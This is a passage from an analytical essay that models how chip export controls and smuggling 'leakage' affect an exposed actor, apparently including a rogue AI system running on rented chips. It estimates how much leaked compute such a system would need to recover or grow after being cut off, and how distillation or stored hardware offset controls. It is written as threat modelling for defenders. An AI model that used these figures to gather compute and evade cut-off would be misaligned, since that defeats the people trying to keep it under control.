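Controls on chips do little to stop this improvement from reaching an exposed actor. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap is six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). The leakage rate for published software is in effect close to 100%, with a delay of a few months.

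The actor's position relative to its rivals could improve even though they have the same software and more chips to run it on, because a large advantage in computing power seems to give only a fairly short lead in quality. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 16 times as much training compute gives a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, recovers roughly half of that lead.

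Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of relative computing power would set an actor back about three and a quarter months. The actor in the example has 40% of its old share after two years, which is about 1.3 halvings, so it would be about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. This is a rough calculation from a second-hand account of one estimate, and it assumes the relation is smooth. It also covers only the quality of the models. The actor would still run 60% fewer copies than if it had kept its share, and companies could refuse to let it use the models it wanted to distil.

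### Assets held before exposure

An actor that already has what it needs can ignore the controls for a while. AI hardware generally lasts several years, and Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. In the model, with no leakage and G = 2.6, the actor's share falls from 1% to 0.15% after two years, but it still has all 200,000 chips.

This objection weakens the case for secrecy only after the actor has built up its stock of chips. Before that, it supports the rival inference, because if stored chips rather than leakage sustain the actor, catching it before it has them would make a great difference.

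The model also assumes that the actor keeps the machines it had, which is reasonable for Russia's machine tools but doubtful for an AI system on rented chips. If the chips' owners cut off its access on the day of exposure, its share after t years is f × L × (1 − 1/G^t). With the same figures, that is 0.18% after one year and 0.26% after two, compared with 0.57% and 0.40% for an actor that kept its machines. The long-run share is the same in both cases, so losing the initial machines matters most to an actor with short-term goals.

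### When the leakage rate changes

Leakage may fall as defenders learn or rise as the actor learns. When the stock of chips is growing fast, the latest leakage rate matters most. With G = 2.6, chips less than two years old make up 85% of the world's total. If half of an actor's purchases get through in the first year and a tenth in the second, its share after two years is 0.33%. If the order is reversed, its share is 0.48%.

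If a smuggling route carries the same number of chips every year, its leakage rate falls, because the amount the actor would otherwise have bought keeps rising. A route that supplies 30% of the actor's normal purchases in the first year supplies less than 12% in the second.

Estimates of smuggling into China don't settle whether smugglers are supplying a growing or shrinking share of the world's newly installed computing power. Between 2024 and 2025, the median estimate of smuggling grew by a factor of 2.2 on ChinaTalk's figures and 3 on Epoch AI's, while newly installed computing power worldwide grew by a factor of 2.7. The smuggled share therefore fell on ChinaTalk's figures and rose slightly on Epoch AI's. The ranges around both estimates are so wide that either could be right.

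Defenders have a structural advantage because a few companies own most of the machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If those five could reliably recognise and refuse an exposed customer, it would have to look for machines in the remaining 29%. That remainder is still almost 6 million H100-equivalents, thousands of times what a small rogue system would need.

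### Which leakage rates favour which side

Solving the model for leakage gives the rate that each aim requires. The figures below use G = 2.6. Those for replacing worn-out chips also assume that a fifth of the original stock fails each year, an invented rate.

| Aim | Leakage rate needed |
|---|---|
| Replace worn-out chips in the first year | 12.5% |
| Replace worn-out chips in the third year | 2% |
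| Double its own stock within one year | 63% |
| Double its own stock within two years | 17% |
| Keep at least half its share indefinitely | 50% |
| Keep at least nine tenths of its share indefinitely | 90% |

At a leakage rate of a few per cent, the actor's machines at first fail faster than it can replace them. That favours the rival inference, unless the actor started with spare machines or very small needs. The leakage rate needed to replace failed machines then drops quickly, because a small fraction of a fast-growing supply soon becomes a large number of chips.

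If leakage is between about 15% and 50%, whether it is enough depends on the actor's aim. An actor that wants a fixed amount can get it within a few years, so the third premise holds for it. An actor that has to compete with unrestricted buyers loses more than half its position, and secrecy before exposure is very valuable to it.

An exposed actor that has to keep pace with other buyers can acquire enough assets only if leakage is around 90% or more, and even then it would keep pace only with the average buyer. If its budget were fixed, a 300% premium on everything it buys would make this impossible, however willing its suppliers were.

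How much leakage would be enough depends on the deadline. An AI system that lost all its rented machines on exposure would need a leakage rate of 17% to get back to its original size in two years, but 63% to do it in one.
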